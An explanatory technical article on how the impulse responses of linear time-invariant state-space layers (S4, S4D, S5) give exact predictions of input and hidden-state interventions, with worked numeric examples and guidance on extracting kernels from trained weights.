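# Impulse responses of time-invariant state-space layers as exact predictions of what an intervention does

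## State-space layers, impulse responses and interventions

A state-space layer is a component of neural networks that process sequences, such as audio samples, image pixels in reading order, or text tokens. It carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next and computes each output from that state. In the models S4, S4D and S5, the layer is linear and follows the same rule at every step, so a single sequence of numbers, the impulse response, completely describes how each input affects every later output. Anyone with the trained weights can compute the impulse response and use it to work out how changing one input would change the layer's output, without running the layer again. This does not hold for some other parts of the network.

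### The recurrence and the convolution

A sequence layer takes in a sequence u_0, u_1, u_2, … and returns a sequence y_0, y_1, y_2, … of the same length. In the simplest case every u_k and every y_k is one number, and the layer has a single channel. A state-space layer then computes two equations at each step:

x_k = A x_{k-1} + B u_k

y_k = C x_k + D u_k

The hidden state x_k is a vector of N numbers. A is an N × N matrix that multiplies the old state, B is a column vector that maps the new input into the state, C is a row vector that maps the state to the output, and D is a number that scales the current input's direct contribution to the output. Gradient descent sets all four during training.

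The layer is linear because, from a zero starting state, doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. It is time-invariant because A, B, C and D are the same at every step and do not depend on the input, so delaying the input by ten steps only delays the output by ten steps. In *How to Train Your HiPPO*, Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022) treat time-varying matrices as the general case and point out that constant ones make the system equivalent to a convolution.

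A few lines of algebra show the equivalence. Start from x_{-1} = 0 and apply the first equation repeatedly:

x_0 = B u_0

x_1 = A B u_0 + B u_1

x_2 = A² B u_0 + A B u_1 + B u_2

Multiplying by C and adding the direct term gives the output at any step:

y_k = C A^k B u_0 + C A^{k-1} B u_1 + … + C B u_k + D u_k

Apart from the direct term, each input appears once, multiplied by a number that depends only on how many steps ago it arrived. With K_k = C A^k B for that number, the sum is a convolution of the input with the sequence K_0, K_1, K_2, …, which is the layer's kernel. It is also its impulse response: feed in a single 1 followed by zeros, and the output is K_0 + D, then K_1, K_2 and so on. (The kernel leaves out D, which is easy to forget at lag zero.) A layer with a one-number state, A = 0.9, B = 1 and C = 0.5 has the kernel 0.5, 0.45, 0.405, 0.3645, …

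In *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) train with the convolution, which handles the whole sequence in parallel, and generate with the recurrence, which needs only the current state. *The Annotated S4*, a tutorial with working code by Rush and Karamcheti (2022), tests that the two forms are equivalent by running 16 random inputs through both forms of a random system with four state numbers and checking that the outputs agree within numerical tolerance. The same test is a good first check for a kernel extracted from a trained model.

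Control texts often write the update as x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k, so an input reaches the output through the state one step later, and the response at lag k is C A^{k-1} B. *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger, 2024) uses this update but gives the convolution sum for the other convention, in which an input affects the state at the same step. Combining the two formulas therefore gives a kernel that is off by one step.

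### From continuous time to steps

An S4 model does not learn A and B directly. It learns a system that runs in continuous time,

x'(t) = A_c x(t) + B_c u(t),

and converts it into a step-by-step one with a further learned number, the step size Δ. This conversion is called discretization, and two rules for it are common. The zero-order hold treats each input as a signal that stays constant for a time Δ until the next one arrives, and solves the equation exactly for that staircase (I is the identity matrix):

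A = exp(Δ A_c),  B = A_c^{-1} (exp(Δ A_c) − I) B_c

The bilinear rule approximates the matrix exponential by a ratio of two simple terms:

A = (I − (Δ/2) A_c)^{-1} (I + (Δ/2) A_c),  B = (I − (Δ/2) A_c)^{-1} Δ B_c

C and D carry over unchanged. S4 uses the bilinear rule. Gu, Goel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Structured State Spaces* that they chose it because it needs only matrix products and inverses, which take little computation for S4's matrices, and because it had performed about as well as the zero-order hold in their earlier work.

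Δ sets the layer's time scale. It enters both rules only as a factor on A_c and B_c, so halving it stretches the kernel over roughly twice as many steps. Gu and colleagues used this in the S4 paper, where they trained a speech classifier on recordings of 16,000 samples, then tested it on such recordings at half the sampling rate, changing nothing but Δ. Accuracy fell only from 98.3 to 96.3 percent. S4 draws its initial values of Δ from between 0.001 and 0.1, evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the time scales of two channels in an untrained layer can differ by a factor of up to 100.

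The choice of rule seems to matter little for accuracy. Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained models with each in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, which introduced S4D, and found little difference. But the choice can matter a great deal to someone reading a kernel off trained weights. A common initialization for S4D, one of several listed in *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025), makes A_c diagonal with entries −1/2 + iπn for n = 0, 1, 2, …, so that each number in the state decays and oscillates independently of the others. With Δ = 0.1, the rules agree to four decimal places for n = 0. For n = 31, the zero-order hold multiplies the magnitude of the state number by 0.951 per step and the bilinear rule by 0.998, so after 100 steps the first leaves 0.7 percent of it and the second about 82 percent. This is an extreme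 case, with the largest initial step size and a fast oscillation, but an analyst who applies the wrong rule there will badly misjudge the layer's memory.

Finding out which discretization rule a particular model uses requires checking its code or configuration, because the model's name doesn't identify the rule. The S4D paper uses the bilinear rule for its base version but allows either that or the zero-order hold, while Amo Alonso and colleagues list S4D under exact discretization, which is the zero-order hold.

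### A whole S4 block

Real networks carry many channels, typically between 32 and 1,024 on the smaller benchmarks that Amo Alonso and colleagues describe. S4 gives each of its H channels its own one-input, one-output system, with its own Δ, and these systems exchange nothing with each other. The block then needs further parts to combine the channels and to make the network more than one long linear filter. In Rush and Karamcheti's code the order is as follows. The state-space layer runs on every channel. A smooth nonlinear function called GELU acts on each resulting number. A linear layer mixes the H channels at each step. A residual connection adds the block's original input to the result, and layer normalization rescales the H numbers at each step to a common mean and spread. (The code also has dropout, which randomly zeroes some values during training and does nothing afterwards.)

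| Part of the block | Carries information between steps | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| State-space layer, one system per channel | yes | yes |
| GELU | no | no |
| Channel mixing | no | yes, apart from a constant |
| Residual connection | no | yes |
| Layer normalization | no | no |

In this block, only the linear, time-invariant part carries information between steps, and every nonlinearity acts within a single step. A kernel is informative about a trained network only because of this separation. The separation holds only within one block, because the next block's state-space layer receives a signal that has already passed through a GELU and a normalization. The S4 paper states explicitly that the deep network is nonlinear even though its core module is linear.

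The position of the normalization also matters. Rush and Karamcheti put it last, so a change to the block's input reaches the recurrence unaltered. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) puts it first, so the same change passes through a nonlinear step before reaching the recurrence. It is safer to specify any change at the state-space layer's own input u.

S5, introduced in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022), replaces the H separate systems with one system that takes in all channels together. Each K_k is then an H × H matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the response of output channel i, k steps later, to a unit input on channel j. Since the system already mixes the channels, S5 drops the separate mixing layer. Smith and colleagues count the activation function and the mixing as part of an "S4 layer" and therefore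 call that layer nonlinear. Other authors use the term for the linear recurrence alone, and a statement such as "the layer's response is exact" is true only in that sense.

### From linear state-space layers to Mamba

*Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers* (Gu, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) brought the recurrence into deep learning in this form, but its layer was too slow and used too much memory for routine use. Later that year, S4 restructured the matrix A so that the computation ran up to 30 times faster with up to 400 times less memory. S4 was also the first model to do better than guessing on Path-X, where the task is to decide whether a path joins two markers in an image presented as 16,384 successive pixels. In 2022 S4D reduced A to its diagonal, S5 merged the separate systems into one, and H3, the layer in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*,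 combined two linear systems by multiplication. Fu and colleagues designed H3 after finding that a two-layer S4D network scored only 35.6 percent on a task that requires recalling which token followed a marker, where attention and H3 both scored 100. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made Δ, B and C depend on the current input, so the layer no longer has a fixed kernel. They argued that a fixed kernel ties the response to a fixed spacing, whereas the distance between a relevant word and the place where it is needed varies in text. Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 keep the input dependence, as *TIDES* (2026) notes.

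Time-invariant layers have since become a minority interest, though work on how to initialize diagonal models continued in 2025. The clearest recent example is CodeSSM, a 12-layer model for code search and classification. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as built on S4D, with one forward and one backward kernel per layer, each shared by all channels. Its S4D layers can therefore be described by 24 kernels in total. The model also multiplies the two kernels' outputs together, which takes it beyond the plain linear case. Wu and colleagues concede that such models have limited real-world application so far and that nobody has scaled them to billions of parameters and trillions of tokens. The H3 models that Fu and colleagues trained in 2022, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, are only a partial exception because they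 were hybrids that kept two attention layers. Exact kernel analysis therefore applies today mostly to research models and specialized ones, and hardly at all to the large language models in general use.

### Interventions

An intervention is a change to an input or a hidden state at one step, while everything else runs as before. An input intervention replaces u_j with u_j + δ, and a state intervention replaces x_j with x_j + v, where v is a vector of the same dimension as the state. The effect is the difference between the later outputs with the change and without it. The intervention map is the function that takes the size and place of the change and gives the effect at each later step.

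Researchers intervene on networks because observation alone cannot separate cause from correlation. A number in the hidden state may rise whenever a certain word appears and still have no influence on the output. Changing only that number tests whether it has any. Two common interventions are ablation, which sets a signal to zero, and patching, which overwrites it with a value from a different run. Both fit the definition if δ is the new value minus the old one. The old value has to come from the unaltered run, so the δ for an ablation varies with the input even where the map from δ to its effect does not.

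When a model generates a sequence, its output at each step becomes its input at the next, so a change at step j also alters later inputs unless the experimenter holds them fixed. The kernel gives the response with those later inputs held fixed.

In most networks, no formula gives the intervention map. As Gu, Johnson and colleagues observed when they introduced linear state-space layers, ordinary recurrent networks apply an activation function between time steps. The effect of a change then depends on the state at that point. Suppose the state is a single number and the new state is tanh(old state + input), where tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out near 1. Raising the input from 0 to 0.5 increases the new state by 0.46 if the old state was 0, but by only 0.003, about 150 times less, if it was 3. Which case applies depends on the rest of the sequence. Attention has the same problem,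 because the weight it gives each token depends on the other tokens.

To measure the effect of changing an input, a researcher can run the network with and without the change and subtract the outputs. The result applies only to that input sequence, step and size of change. Testing every position in a 1,000-step sequence, for one channel and one size of change, takes 1,001 runs, including the unaltered one, and a different sequence needs a new set of runs. In a time-invariant state-space layer, the subtraction cancels everything except the effect of the change, which the kernel gives. For example, in a layer whose state is a single number, with A = 0.9, B = 1 and C = 0.5, adding 2 to the input at step 10 raises the output at step 12 by 2 × 0.405 = 0.81, whatever the other inputs are.

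## Predicting the effect of an intervention inside one layer

### Subtracting two runs

To prove that the kernel is exact, we run a time-invariant state-space layer twice from the same starting state, changing only the input u_s to u_s + δ in the second run. The states and outputs are x_t and y_t in the first run and x'_t and y'_t in the second, and e_t = x'_t − x_t is the difference between the states.

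Before step s the two runs are identical, so e_{s-1} = 0. At step s,

e_s = [A x_{s-1} + B (u_s + δ)] − [A x_{s-1} + B u_s] = B δ

At every later step both runs receive the same input, so the input term cancels:

e_t = [A x'_{t-1} + B u_t] − [A x_{t-1} + B u_t] = A e_{t-1}

Repeating this t − s times gives e_t = A^{t-s} B δ. The outputs differ by C e_t, plus Dδ at step s itself:

y'_t − y_t = K_{t-s} δ for t > s, and (K_0 + D) δ for t = s

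The result does not depend on the other inputs or on the starting state, which need not be zero. The proof does not require δ to be small.

The derivation uses time invariance only in multiplying the difference by the same A at every step. If the matrices changed from step to step on a fixed schedule, the subtraction would give C_t A_t ⋯ A_{s+1} B_s δ, which is still exact but depends on s and t separately. *State-Free Inference of State-Space Models* (2024) draws the same distinction between general linear systems, where the coefficient depends on absolute time as well as the lag, and time-invariant ones, where it depends only on the lag. In Mamba, the matrices depend on the input, so changing u_s also changes A at step s. This adds to e_s the term (A'_s − A_s) x_{s-1}, which depends on all the earlier inputs.

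A layer with two state numbers is enough to show every kind of intervention. Let

A = diag(0.9, 0.5), B = (1, 1), C = (1, −0.5), D = 0

so that K_k = 0.9^k − 0.5 × 0.5^k, which gives 0.5, 0.65, 0.685, 0.6665, 0.6249, … Adding 2 to u_5 raises y_5 by 1, y_6 by 1.3, y_7 by 1.37 and y_8 by 1.333. The effect grows for two steps before it shrinks, because the second state number counts against the output and fades faster than the first.

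An off-by-one error in the kernel would show up here. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a language model built from long convolutions, pairs an update that delays each input by one step with the filter for an update with no delay. Run as written, the recurrence raises y_7 by 1.3, but the filter predicts an increase of 1.37.

The prediction is exact apart from rounding, which can make the measured effect less accurate than the predicted one. Single-precision numbers carry about seven significant digits, so subtracting two outputs near 1,000 cannot resolve an effect much below 0.0001. Calculating the effect from the kernel avoids this problem because it never forms the two large outputs. Measuring with a large δ, and then with one ten times larger, helps when comparing the two methods. If the measured effect doesn't grow tenfold, the measurement has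 probably included something nonlinear, such as the activation function after the layer.

### Finite changes and derivatives

Many interpretability methods avoid the second run by using a derivative. Attribution patching, a common one, multiplies the gradient of some output score with respect to an internal activation by the proposed change in that activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give the error of this estimate. If M(a) is the score as a function of the activation a, and δ is the change, then the true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a) and the estimate is the gradient times δ. The difference is ½ δᵀHδ plus a remainder that they bound by the cube of the size of δ. H, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how much M curves. On Llama-3.1-8B, a correction for curvature applied in five small steps removed up to 82 percent of the error.

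In a time-invariant state-space layer, the map from u_s to y_t has no curvature, so H and the remainder are both zero. The derivative K_{t-s} therefore gives the exact effect of a change in u_s, whether the change is 0.001 or 1,000. In the earlier tanh example, the derivative at zero is 1, and using it would predict that adding 3 to the input adds 3 to the state, but the state rises by only 0.995.

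Physicists call this result linear response. In *Understanding causation via correlations and linear response theory*, Baldovin, Cecconi and Vulpiani (2020) study systems in which a matrix A and random noise drive several quantities, and find that the response after t steps is A^t. They note that the perturbation need not be small in their linear example. For nonlinear systems, Chibbaro, Furtlehner and colleagues (2025), in *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data*, have to perturb one quantity slightly, follow the perturbed and unperturbed paths, and average the difference over many repetitions.

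The distinction matters when the same influence score is used for older and newer state-space models, such as S4 and Mamba. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) measure an input's influence on a later output by the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to that input. In S4 this score is |K_{t-s}|, so it determines the size of any finite effect, but not its sign. In Mamba it describes only small changes around one particular input, so a claim about large changes needs a separate test. Wang and colleagues ran one on images fed in as 1,024 pixels with the classification token at the end. Noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4 to 12.6 percent, while noise in the first 32 cut it only to 65.8 percent. This difference is consistent with influence scores that fall with distance.

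### Replacing inputs and changing several

Replacing u_s with r changes the input by δ = r − u_s. If u_5 was 3, zeroing it therefore lowers y_7 by 3 × 0.685 = 2.055.

A common alternative to zero is the average value over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. In a time-invariant layer, the two ablations differ by K_{t-s} m at every later output, where m is the average, and this difference is the same for every sequence. With mean ablation, the average of m − u_s over the dataset is zero, so the average signed effect is also zero, however large the kernel. Averaging raw output changes would therefore make every input seem not to matter, and averaging absolute or squared changes avoids this.

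When several inputs change, their effects add:

y'_t − y_t = Σ_{s≤t} K_{t-s} δ_s + D δ_t

The proof is the same subtraction, with a term Bδ_s entering at each changed step s. Adding 2 to u_5 and subtracting 1 from u_6 changes y_7 by 1.37 − 0.65 = 0.72. In a nonlinear network, the joint effect of two changes generally differs from the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Wang attribute the leading part of this difference to the mixed second derivatives, which are also zero within the layer.

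Additivity allows an analyst to design an intervention that cancels another. After adding 2 to u_5, subtract 2.8 from u_6 and add 0.9 to u_7. The state difference at step 7 is then

first number: 2 × 0.81 − 2.8 × 0.9 + 0.9 = 0

second number: 2 × 0.25 − 2.8 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 0

The outputs at steps 5 and 6 change by 1 and −0.1, respectively, but every output from step 7 onward is exactly the same as in the unaltered run. If any of the original change remained in y_8, then either the assumed A, B or C was wrong or the layer was not linear.

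### The input map as a matrix

For a sequence of L steps, all these effects fit into one L × L matrix T, with the change in the outputs equal to T times the change in the inputs. The entry in row t and column s is K_{t-s} for t ≥ s, with D added on the diagonal, and zero for t < s. The example gives, for the first five steps:

| | u_0 | u_1 | u_2 | u_3 | u_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
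| y_1 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y_2 | 0.685 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| y_3 | 0.6665 | 0.685 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0 |
| y_4 | 0.6249 | 0.6665 | 0.685 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

A column shows how one input change affects every output, and a row shows how much each input contributes to one output. In a causal layer, the entries above the diagonal are zero because a change cannot affect an earlier output. The backward kernels in CodeSSM, the code-search model, fill the upper triangle instead. A matrix with constant diagonals is called a Toeplitz matrix, and Poli and colleagues use this form for the general convolution.

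A lower-triangular matrix for 1,000 steps has 500,500 entries on and below the diagonal, but if it is Toeplitz, its diagonals are constant and the first column contains every value. One pair of runs that differ only in their input at step 0 therefore determines the effect of every input change within those 1,000 steps. *Provable Benefits of Complex Parameterizations for Structured State Space Models* (2024) states the general theorem that any linear map that commutes with delays is convolution with its own impulse response. With a finite filter, such as the one in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (2025), the diagonals are zero beyond the filter's length, so an effect stops completely. A state-space kernel usually fades without reaching zero, at a rate set by the eigenvalues of A.

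Which input matters most depends on which output the rest of the network uses. In a ten-step example, adding 2 to u_0 raises the last output, y_9, by 0.77, and adding 2 to u_5 raises it by 1.25. But a classifier may use the average of all ten outputs. The change to u_0 raises that average by 1.10 and the change to u_5 raises it by only 0.63, because the earlier change affects more of the outputs. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMamba*, encountered this problem with image models. They first scored each image patch by its effect on the final hidden state, and the high scores were concentrated in the image corners, where the scans start and end. They judged this an artifact, since the classifier averages the outputs over all patches, and switched to scoring patches by their influence on the average.

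Their revised score adds up the magnitudes of a patch's separate effects. For a kernel that changes sign, this overstates the effect on the average, because positive and negative effects partly cancel. A signed sum gives the effect on the average exactly, but Baldovin and colleagues, who define a similar cumulative measure, warn that it can be zero even where one quantity clearly affects another. Keeping the whole column avoids having to choose between the two sums.

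### Editing the hidden state

Suppose that the experimenter adds a vector v to the state x_s, after the layer has updated it and before the layer computes y_s. The same subtraction now starts from e_s = v, so

y'_t − y_t = C A^{t-s} v for t ≥ s

In the example, adding 1 to the first state number at step 5 raises y_7 by 0.9² = 0.81. Adding 1 to the second lowers y_7 by 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125. Adding 2 to both is equivalent to adding 2 to u_5, and the effect is again 2 × (0.81 − 0.125) = 1.37. A single input change can move this state only along B, that is, both numbers by the same amount, whereas a state edit can move it in any direction. (If the code edits the state after computing y_s, the first affected output is y_{s+1}, and the formula holds from there.)

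A state edit can leave the current output unchanged and still change later outputs. Adding (1, 2) to x_5 changes y_5 by 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, but it raises y_6 by 0.4 and y_7 by 0.56, because the two contributions decay at different rates and stop cancelling. An experiment that checks only the output at the edited step would miss these later changes.

Replacing one state number with r means adding r minus its old value. Repeated replacements need more care than repeated input changes because an earlier edit alters the value that a later one replaces. Suppose a constant input of 1 has held the second state number at 2, and the experimenter zeroes this number at steps 5, 6 and 7. Using the old value of 2 each time, the predicted effects on y_7 are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, a total of 1.75. But after each edit the number recovers only to 1 before the next, so the second and third edits add smaller vectors,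 and y_7 rises by 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1. The effects still add, but the prediction was wrong because it took the edit sizes from the unaltered run.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) edits the recurrent states of Mamba models in a way that depends on the current state. At every position in the prompt, it replaces the state x with x + (xᵀa)(b − a), where a and b are unit vectors for a source and a target concept. In a time-invariant layer, one could predict the effect of such an edit exactly. The edit multiplies the state by the matrix M = I + (b − a)aᵀ at each step, so the edited layer is another time-invariant state-space layer, with MA and MB in place of A and B and the kernel C (MA)^k MB. The difference between the edited and original kernels gives the whole effect of editing from step 0 onward. In Mamba, the corresponding calculation would hold for only one input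 sequence at a time.

### Swapping in a state from another run

For patching between runs, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calls the run that receives the state the base and the one that supplies it the source, and writes the change as the source state minus the base state. For a state-space layer this is simply v, so the swap at step s changes the later outputs by

C A^{t-s} (x_s^source − x_s^base)

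The hidden state is all that the layer carries forward. After the swap its outputs from step s + 1 onward are therefore those it would give for a spliced sequence, made of the source inputs up to step s and the base inputs after it. This much is true of any recurrent layer. Linearity adds a breakdown of the effect by earlier input, if both runs started from the same state:

C A^{t-s} (x_s^source − x_s^base) = Σ_{j≤s} K_{t-j} (u_j^source − u_j^base)

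Suppose the source run differs from the base run only in that u_3 is higher by 1 and u_5 is lower by 2. Replacing the base run's state at step 5 with the source run's state changes y_7 by 0.625 − 1.37 = −0.745, where the first term comes from u_3 and the second from u_5. Such contributions are hard to separate in other networks. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which swaps internal states in transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, cautions that replacing a whole state may transfer several properties at once, including the meaning of the content and how far the computation has progressed.

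The same paper also moves states between positions in the sequence. In a time-invariant state-space layer, A, B, C and D don't depend on the step number. So if the state from step 40 of the source replaces the state at step 5 of the base, the later outputs are those of a layer that has just received the source's first 41 inputs.

### Coordinates are a choice

The numbers in the hidden state depend on a choice of coordinates that the layer's outputs cannot reveal. Let V be any invertible matrix and describe the state by z = V^{-1} x instead of x. Gu and colleagues prove in the S4 paper (Lemma 3.1) that the layer with matrices V^{-1}AV, V^{-1}B and CV computes the same map from inputs to outputs. For the kernel this takes one line, since every V meets a V^{-1}:

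CV (V^{-1}AV)^k V^{-1}B = C A^k B

An input intervention has the same effect in either description. An edit to a named coordinate may not. In the example, take z_1 = x_1 − x_2 and z_2 = x_2. The layer's matrices become

A = [0.9, 0.4; 0, 0.5], B = (0, 1), C = (1, 0.5)

with a semicolon between the rows of A, and the kernel is still 0.5, 0.65, 0.685, and so on. Now add 1 to the second coordinate at step 5. In the original description y_7 falls by 0.125. In the new one it rises by 0.685. Yet z_2 and x_2 are the same number in every unaltered run, so no amount of recording would tell them apart. They differ in what the experimenter holds fixed: editing x_2 leaves x_1 alone, while editing z_2 leaves x_1 − x_2 alone and so raises x_1 as well.

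A finding such as "coordinate 3 controls the output" is therefore incomplete until the author says which coordinates the code uses. This matters in practice for S4, which rewrites its initial matrix A in a different basis to compute the kernel quickly, so the third number in the stored state may not be the third number in the system that the theory describes. Even a change of scale alters the result, since multiplying one coordinate by 10 and adjusting B and C to match means that adding 1 to that coordinate has a tenth of the effect.

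Some state interventions have the same effect in every basis. Swapping the whole state is one, as long as both runs use the same coordinates. If the eigenvalues of A are all different, zeroing the mode with eigenvalue 0.9 is another, because A determines that component. But the effect of adding 1 to that mode depends on how the mode is scaled. Methods that swap only part of the state along perpendicular directions, or that measure a component by a dot product, as the Mamba edits above do, also depend on the basis, because most choices of V change angles and lengths.

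A layer's behaviour over a limited time doesn't even determine its modes. *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs* (2021) shows that a layer with T state numbers can match any kernel of length T using any T distinct nonzero eigenvalues, given a suitable C. Two layers that match the same kernel with different eigenvalues would respond identically to any input intervention within those T steps, although zeroing "the slowest mode" would have different effects in each. Trained layers usually have far fewer state numbers than steps, which makes this ambiguity much smaller, but it can reappear when the test sequence is short.

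### The layer and the world that produced its data

If the example layer forecasts a city's electricity demand from hourly temperatures, we can prove from its kernel that raising the recorded temperature at hour 5 by 2 degrees raises the forecast at hour 7 by 1.37, but not that a warmer hour 5 would raise actual demand.

Part of the gap is easy to close by changing the later inputs too. The figure of 1.37 holds them fixed, but a city that is warmer at hour 5 will probably be warmer at hour 6 as well. If half of the extra warmth persists from each hour to the next, the inputs at hours 5, 6 and 7 rise by 2, 1 and 0.5, and the forecast for hour 7 rises by 1.37 + 0.65 + 0.25 = 2.27. The kernel gives the right forecast change for any pattern of warming, but the pattern has to come from knowledge of the weather.

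Training rewards a layer for using correlations, whatever their cause. Baldovin and colleagues give a small example in which one quantity drives two others, which rise and fall together even though changing one has no effect on the other. A layer trained to predict the second from the first could forecast quite well and have a large kernel. Changing the layer's input would then change its prediction, even though making the same change in the world would not affect the predicted quantity.

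Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that the two kinds of question need different calculations even for a fully known linear model. They compare two methods of crediting each input for a prediction. The interventional method changes one input and leaves the others alone. For a linear model, the resulting credit is the input's coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. For a state-space layer, this is K_{t-s}(u_s − m) for s < t, which is the mean-ablation effect with its sign reversed. The observational method also credits an input for the information it carries about the others. In a model of five-year mortality that did not use body mass index, the interventional method gave that index no credit, while the observational method gave it some because it correlates with inputs that the model did use.

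Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on practical tasks. In a model of loan defaults, they set an applicant's features to their averages in the order each method ranked them. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, as expected when the question is about the model. For gene data, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model. The observational ranking recovered the 40 genes better, because the sparse model had picked some genes out of correlated groups and ignored others that mattered. Like the interventional method, the kernel describes how the model behaves, so an input with no effect on the layer may still have an effect in the world.

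Good forecasts also do not show that a layer's kernel matches the process that generated the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared explanations of trained models with the processes that generated their data, and found that agreement varied substantially across pairings of model and dataset, even when average performance looked strong. One cause it examines is that equally accurate models can represent the same task in fundamentally different ways. Two layers that forecast demand equally well could therefore have different kernels, and someone planning for a heat wave would need evidence from outside both layers to choose between them.

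## Computing the kernel from trained S4, S4D and S5 weights

These predictions need the values K_k, but a checkpoint (a file of trained weights) usually holds only the parameters of the continuous-time system, often in a transformed form and with half of the state left out. An analyst has to compute K_k from these parameters exactly as the model's own code does. The mathematics takes a few lines for S4D and S5 and rather more for S4, but many mistakes come from conventions in the code.

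### Reading the stored parameters

The official code for S4 and S4D, *s4.py*, stores the logarithm of the step size Δ by default, although a comment there gives softplus as the default function. Computing a trained model's kernel requires the setting used in training.

The eigenvalues of A_c need negative real parts, or the kernel grows without limit. In the S4D paper, Gu and colleagues ensure this by storing a number a and using −exp(a) as the real part. The code tutorial *Diagonal State Space Models (The Annotated S4D)*, by Gu, Karamcheti and Rush, stores the real part itself and replaces any value above −0.0001 with −0.0001. If training has pushed a stored value up to 0.01, the layer still uses −0.0001. With Δ = 0.1, that mode shrinks by about 10 percent over 10,000 steps, but an analyst who used the stored 0.01 would calculate that it grows 22,000-fold. The tutorial's layer also stores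 a vector B that its kernel calculation never uses, so the layer behaves as if every entry of B were 1, whatever values are stored.

Several channels can also share the same A and B. A setting in *s4.py* fixes the number of separate copies, and each channel still has its own C.

Calling the model's own functions to get the discretized A, B and C avoids most of these problems. The formulas below start from those matrices, except for S4, where the fast algorithm uses the continuous-time matrices.

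### S4D: a sum over modes

In S4D, A is diagonal. Each entry λ_n on the diagonal is an eigenvalue, and the matrix power splits into powers of single numbers:

K_k = Σ_n w_n λ_n^k, with w_n = C_n B_n

The mode weight w_n sets how much of mode n appears in the kernel. Multiplying the row of mode weights by an N × L Vandermonde matrix, whose row n contains the powers 1, λ_n, λ_n², …, λ_n^{L-1}, gives all L kernel values at once. This takes about N × L multiplications. The S4D paper notes that a program can generate the matrix entries as needed instead of storing them. The tutorial does the whole calculation in two lines.

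B_n is the discretized value, which under the zero-order hold is roughly Δ times the stored value for slow modes. With Δ = 0.001, skipping the conversion makes the kernel about 1,000 times too large. An exception is Dirac, a third discretization rule offered by lrnnx, a library of linear recurrent models. It treats each input as an instantaneous pulse and leaves B unscaled.

The λ_n and w_n are generally complex, but the kernel has to be real. In a real system, complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, λ and λ̄, with conjugate weights. The imaginary parts cancel in the sum:

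w λ^k + w̄ λ̄^k = 2 Re(w λ^k)

One member of each pair is therefore enough, so the code stores only one. For example, a single stored mode with λ = 0.8 + 0.4i and w = 0.5 − 0.25i represents a system with two real state numbers and gives the kernel 1, 1, 0.8, 0.48, 0.128, −0.179, …

Implementations differ on the factor of 2. The Vandermonde function in *s4.py* returns twice the real part. The tutorial and the S5 code in Smith and colleagues' appendix also keep half of the eigenvalues, but they take the real part without doubling it. Both conventions work because training adjusts C to whichever factor the code applies. A kernel computed with a different convention from the one used in training will be wrong by a factor of 2.

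### S4: avoiding powers of a matrix

S4 starts training from the HiPPO matrix, which makes the hidden state a compressed record of the input so far. The S4 paper reports that using this matrix instead of a random one had raised accuracy on handwritten digits, read one pixel at a time, from 60 to 98 percent. The HiPPO matrix has distinct eigenvalues, so in principle a change of coordinates would make it diagonal and allow the S4D formula to be used. But Gu and colleagues prove that the matrix V for this change has entries as large as 2^{4N/3}, which is about 5 × 10^25 for N = 64. Single precision keeps only about seven digits, so rounding errors would be too large to recover the kernel.

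Their solution is to write the HiPPO matrix as a normal matrix minus a rank-one matrix, which is the product of a column and a row. A normal matrix becomes diagonal under a unitary change of coordinates. Such a change preserves lengths and so does not magnify rounding errors. In the new coordinates,

A_c = Λ − P Q*

where Λ is diagonal, P and Q are column vectors, and the star means conjugate transpose. This is the diagonal-plus-low-rank form, and a checkpoint stores Λ, P and sometimes Q, rather than A_c.

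Powers of the discretized matrix are still expensive, since the P Q* term mixes all the modes. S4 avoids them by first computing the kernel's truncated generating function, the polynomial

K̂(z) = K_0 + K_1 z + K_2 z² + … + K_{L-1} z^{L-1}

The roots of unity are the L complex numbers for which z^L = 1. The values of K̂ at these points are the discrete Fourier transform of the kernel, so an inverse fast Fourier transform (FFT) recovers K_0 to K_{L-1} from them. The polynomial is also a finite geometric series, with the sum

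K̂(z) = C (I − A^L z^L) (I − zA)^{-1} B

At a root of unity z^L is 1, so the first bracket is the same at all L points. S4 merges it into the output vector as C̃ = C (I − A^L), which leaves

K̂(z) = C̃ (I − zA)^{-1} B

The one-number layer with A = 0.9, B = 1 and C = 0.5 illustrates this. For L = 4, C̃ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6561) = 0.17195. At z = 1 the formula gives 0.17195 / 0.1 = 1.7195, which is the sum of the four kernel values, 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + 0.3645. At z = −1 it gives 0.17195 / 1.9 = 0.0905, which is the sum with alternating signs, 0.5 − 0.45 + 0.405 − 0.3645.

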